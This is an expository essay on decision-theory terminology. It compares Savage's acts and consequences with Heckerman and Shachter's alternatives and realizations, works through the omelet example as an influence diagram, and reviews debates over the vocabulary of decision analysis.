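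The word "alternative" also suggests that choosing one thing means giving up the others. Savage's wording is looser, since he says that "one or more acts" is to be chosen. Hansson uses a conversation between Bob and Cynthia to explain why decision theorists want alternatives to be mutually exclusive. Bob says he has two alternatives for tomorrow, a lecture on Kant in the morning and a concert in the evening. Cynthia replies that he could go to both, so he has three alternatives: only the lecture, only the concert, or both. She leaves out a fourth, going to neither. Her alternatives are mutually exclusive, but the list is complete only if Bob has already decided to attend at least one event.

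People easily overlook doing nothing when they list acts, because it hardly sounds like an act. It sounds more natural as an alternative. In Spradlin's example of a simple decision, a car owner chooses among no collision insurance, a policy with a $100 deductible and one with a $500 deductible. Savage's theory can handle this choice, because going without insurance has a consequence in each state and is therefore an act that gets its own row.

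Hansson calls a list of alternatives closed if nobody can add to it, such as the candidates in an election, and open if somebody might still think of another, such as ways to spend an evening. Open lists are very common in life, but decision theorists usually assume closed ones because a problem with an open list generally has no definitive solution. Someone planning an evening can also close the list herself by deciding to consider only staying at home and going to the cinema. Savage did this for the cook when he wrote that it was "perhaps" not too great an oversimplification to allow only three acts.

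An alternative is the same thing as an act in the passage that Heckerman and Shachter quote, where Savage counts three acts, but not in his formal theory, where there are 36. Some of those 36 produce a six-egg omelet from five good eggs and a rotten one, which nobody would call an alternative that the cook has. The newer word therefore makes it harder to confuse what a person can do with the functions she has to rank for Savage's theorem.

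The meaning of "alternative" has shifted a little even among analysts. In their 1994 paper, Heckerman and Shachter used "alternatives" for the possible values of a single decision variable. In the 1995 conference paper, an alternative assigns a value to every decision variable at once. When someone gets dressed, a striped shirt is an alternative in the earlier sense, and a whole outfit is one in the later sense. Spradlin follows the earlier usage and calls a full set of choices a strategy, such as keeping an old car and not buying collision insurance for it.

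"Option" causes more trouble. Philosophers such as Hedden use it for anything a person could choose. Howard restricts it to an alternative that lets the person make a new decision after learning something. Spradlin's example is paying now for the right to drill an oil well after geological tests, as opposed to simply drilling. By Howard's definition, the cook's only option is to break the egg into the saucer, because he then sees the egg and decides what to do with it. Smith (2004), in *Precise Decision Language*, would instead call the later decision the option. He points out that we speak of an option clause in a contract but don't call the whole contract an option.

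### Results that nobody cares about

Heckerman and Shachter chose the word "realization" to suit the way analysts build models. Analysts rarely describe a result in one phrase such as "five-egg omelet". They use a list of chance variables, and many of these, such as whether a patient takes the drug his physician recommends, matter only because they affect something else.

The 1994 paper has a good example, though Heckerman and Shachter use it for another purpose. A person is deciding whether to smoke and whether to change her diet. The model includes her genes, lung cancer, her "cardiovascular status" and how long she lives. "Cardiovascular status" is too vague, since it might mean her blood pressure over a week or how much exercise gives her chest pain. Even a clairvoyant could not tell its value, so it fails what analysts call the *clarity test*. To pass, she might redefine it as the average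 diameter of her major coronary arteries, measured one year from now by an X-ray technique called angiography.

The new definition is much clearer, but it no longer describes anything she wants. She may dread a heart attack, but she probably doesn't care about a tenth of a millimeter in diameter. The diameter belongs in the model because it helps to predict how long she will live. "Consequence" is a misleading name for the diameter if the word implies that she cares about it.

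A better argument for a new word, which Heckerman and Shachter don't make, is that a realization can include facts the act didn't cause, such as her genes. In their framework, a realization gives a value to every chance variable, and these can include the state of the world. If they do, the realization when the cook throws away a good egg includes the fact that the egg was good. That fact isn't a consequence of throwing the egg away in any ordinary sense, whether or not he cares about it.

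McNamee and Celona divide the factors in a decision into decision factors, which the person controls completely, and chance factors, which the person doesn't control at all. The number of eggs in the omelet fits neither category, because it depends on both the cook's choice and whether the egg is good. Heckerman and Shachter count that number as a chance variable.

Whether something is a decision variable or a chance variable also depends on who is making the decision. In *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, Shachter considers a screening test for a disease. The treatment is a decision variable for a patient who will choose it herself, but a chance variable for a health service deciding whether to offer the test, because somebody else will choose the treatment.

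### The omelet as an influence diagram

Analysts often draw these variables in an *influence diagram*, a graph of the decision. Howard and James Matheson introduced this kind of diagram in a paper of about 1980. *Influence Diagrams*, an appendix to the *Handbook of Decision Analysis*, explains that Howard and Matheson wanted something both people and computers could understand. In the 1994 paper, squares stand for decision variables and ovals for chance variables. A double oval stands for a chance variable whose value is certain once we know the values of the variables with arrows pointing to it. A diamond is the *utility node*, which holds the person's utilities.

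The meaning of an arrow depends on where it ends. An arrow into a square means that the person will know the value of the variable at the arrow's start when she decides. An arrow into an oval means that the oval's probabilities may depend on the variable at the arrow's start. Leaving out an arrow into an oval is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because it means that some variables are independent, given others.

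In the diagram for the omelet, a square represents what the cook does with the egg, and an oval represents whether the egg is good. Three double ovals represent the number of eggs in the omelet, the number of good eggs wasted and whether there is a saucer to wash. The first two have arrows from both the square and the oval. The saucer has one only from the square, since whether the egg is good doesn't affect it. All three double ovals have arrows to a diamond.

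There is no arrow between the square and the egg. An arrow from the square to the egg would mean that the cook's choice could affect how likely the egg was to be good, and an arrow from the egg to the square would mean that he knew the egg's condition before choosing. The omelet diagram in Heckerman and Shachter's journal article also has no arrow from the act to the state. The article didn't need utility nodes because its subject was causation.

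The diamond now contains everything the cook cares about. Its utilities are the ones used earlier, including the 2 units he loses by throwing away a good egg and the 1 unit he loses by having a saucer to wash.

Suppose he stops minding waste. We then erase the arrow from "good eggs wasted" to the diamond and change nothing else. Throwing the egg away is now worth 8 whether or not it was good, and the saucer is still worth 7 + 2p, where p is his probability that the egg is good. The saucer is now better than throwing the egg away only if p is above 1/2, whereas before p only had to be above 1/4. The number of good eggs wasted is still part of what happens, but it no longer affects his choice. If his wife used the same diagram with the arrow put back, they would agree about what each alternative leads to and disagree only about how much they like it.

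### Looking at the egg before deciding

An influence diagram can also show a decision made in stages, which Savage's framework has to represent as a choice among policies. Shachter describes an oil prospector who decides whether to order a seismic test and then whether to drill. An arrow runs from the test report to the drilling decision because she will have read the report by then. If she orders no test, the report has the value "not available".

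The cook's saucer works the same way. The first square represents his decision whether to use the saucer, and the second his decision whether to add the egg or throw it out. A variable between them represents what he sees, which can be "good", "rotten" or "not available". It has arrows from the egg and the first square, and an arrow to the second square.

We solve the diagram by starting with the last decision. If he has used the saucer and sees a good egg, adding it is worth 9 and throwing it out is worth 8 − 2 − 1 = 5. If he sees a rotten one, adding it is worth −1, because he has no omelet and a saucer to wash, and throwing it out is worth 7. So he adds a good egg and throws out a rotten one, and using the saucer is worth 7 + 2p. If he doesn't use the saucer, he learns nothing and gets the larger of 10p and 8 − 2p. These three scores match those in the original table, but he didn't have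 to list the foolish policies, such as adding only a rotten egg.

What he sees has no arrow to the diamond, because he cares about the sight of the egg only for what it lets him do. Heckerman and Shachter wanted a neutral word for this kind of thing.

### What the arrows leave out

The name "influence diagram" is misleading, because an arrow need not mean that one thing influences another. Howard later called a diagram with only uncertainties a "relevance diagram". An arrow in it means that learning about one uncertainty may change the probabilities of the other.

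A missing arrow can also mislead. If a diagram of a bet on a fair coin leaves out how the coin lands, it needs no arrow from the bet to whether the bettor wins, even though winning is responsive to the bet.

Heckerman and Shachter avoid this by putting diagrams into what they call *canonical form*. Every chance variable that responds to a decision must be a double oval, with a path of arrows leading to it from that decision. All the uncertainty is then in variables that no decision can affect, and together these serve as Savage's state. The omelet diagram is already in this form, since its only uncertain variable is the egg. The bettor's diagram would need an oval for how the coin lands, with one arrow from that oval to winning and another from her bet to winning.

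In the prospector's diagram, what she spends on drilling is uncertain, but it also depends on whether she drills. Shachter therefore adds a variable for what drilling would cost if she did it. She can't affect that cost, so she can ask how much it would be worth to learn it before deciding.

### Was a new word needed?

Readers do take "consequence" to imply concern. Savage called a consequence anything that may happen to the person, but he also wrote of "anything at all about which the person could possibly be concerned". Bradley's *Decision Problems* quotes both phrases and explains consequences as the features of the world that the agent cares about, which is a much stronger condition than "could possibly be concerned". If a careful philosopher reads Savage this way, the footnote guards against a real misunderstanding.

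The theory never had this problem, because it allows two different consequences to have the same utility. For the cook who doesn't mind waste, "five-egg omelet" and "five-egg omelet; one good egg wasted" are two consequences, and both have a utility of 8. An analyst could likewise include artery diameters in Savage's consequences. Renaming consequences "realizations" therefore doesn't let anyone model anything new.

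Recording details nobody cares about multiplies the number of states when the analyst builds states by listing what each act would lead to. Suppose the smoker, who had four states, also records whether her arteries are narrow, medium or wide. Each act now has 2 × 3 = 6 possible results, which gives up to 6² = 36 states. If she cares only about cancer, each of the original four states has become nine that are equivalent for her purposes. The extra detail is worth having only if it helps her judge the probabilities or gives her information before she chooses.

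"Realization" is also an established term in statistics for the value a random variable turns out to have. Spradlin uses "realized value" this way when he defines a median. Borrowing the word makes some sense because, as Smith notes, a random variable is formally a function that assigns a number to each element of a sample space, much as Savage's act assigns a consequence to each state. What the cook gets for breakfast is then the realization of the act he chose.

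But Heckerman and Shachter call every entry in the table a "realization", and only one entry will come about. If the egg is good, "no omelet; five good eggs wasted" will never be realized. "Act" is odd in the same way when it names something the person never does. Renaming acts "alternatives" removes this small oddity, but renaming consequences "realizations" introduces a similar one.

### The journal article of December 1995

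Heckerman and Shachter did not use the new words consistently. Their journal article on the same theory uses "act" and "consequence" throughout its main definitions and quotes Savage without brackets. Much of its text is otherwise nearly identical to the conference paper. A variable in the coin example describes "the possible realizations that we win or not" in the conference paper and "the possible consequences that we win or not" in the article. The maximum number of states is r^a in the conference paper, with r for realizations, and c^a in the article, with c for consequences. This supports their statement that they meant no change in meaning.

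The dates don't settle whether they tried the new words and then abandoned them. They submitted the article in June, and it came out in December 1995, but it is also a Microsoft technical report dated March 1994 and revised in December 1995. The wording with "act" and "consequence" could therefore be older or newer than the conference paper, and they don't explain the difference.

### Who else uses these words

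"Realization" did not catch on as a replacement for "consequence", and it is hard to find anybody outside the conference paper who uses it that way. Keeney and Bradley write "consequence", while Hansson, Spradlin, and McNamee and Celona write "outcome". Bjorndahl and Halpern describe Savage's acts as functions from states to "outcomes". Shachter's own later chapter refers to uncertain variables and their possible values.

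Decision analysts use "outcome" no more neutrally than "consequence". Spradlin defines it as the result of the decision, measured on the scale of the person's values, and says that we consider decisions carefully because we care about outcomes. Smith, however, uses it more neutrally when he writes of the "outcomes of an uncertainty", which could include the diameter of an artery.

Howard (2004) attempted a much larger renaming in *Speaking of Decisions*, where he wanted to limit the language of decision analysis to accurate, familiar and fundamental terms. He proposed "u-value" for utility, "e-value" for expectation and "relevance" for dependence, and he wanted to drop "states of nature". Smith reports that Howard also used "distinction" for what others call an uncertainty and "measure" for a random variable.

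Smith, a former student of Howard's, replied that he had to translate papers in this language into familiar terms before he could follow them. He thought a good vocabulary must also be shared, because decision analysts have to talk to economists, statisticians and engineers. He objected to "measure" in particular because mathematicians already use it for something else. Kirkwood (2004), in *Prospects for a Decision Language*, added that other fields won't change their terms, so decision analysts who change theirs risk isolating themselves.

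By this standard, "alternative" was a good choice and "realization" a poor one. Heckerman and Shachter adopted "alternative" because people were already using it, but "realization" was unfamiliar in their sense and already had another well-known meaning. Hansson finds "state of nature" inadequate because such states can include other people's decisions, and he thinks "scenario" might have been better, but he keeps "state of nature" because it is almost universal. Smith uses "scenario" for a full path through a tree of uncertainties, which Howard calls a "possibility".

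The table below gives the nearest equivalents. In the statistics row, acts match random variables only formally, since statisticians don't usually think of a random variable as something a person chooses. "Loss" in that row is a quantity the decision maker wants to be small. The influence diagrams row assumes canonical form.

| Vocabulary | What the person chooses | What else settles the result | What happens | How much she wants it |
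|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savage | act | state of the world | consequence | utility |
| 1995 conference paper | alternative | state of the world | realization | utility |
| 1995 journal article | act | state of the world | consequence | utility |
| Howard | alternative | distinctions | possibility | u-value |
| Statistics | random variable | element of the sample space | realization | loss |
| Philosophy | option or action | state | consequence or outcome | utility or desirability |
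| Influence diagrams | values of the decision nodes | chance nodes that no decision affects | values of the chance nodes | utility node |
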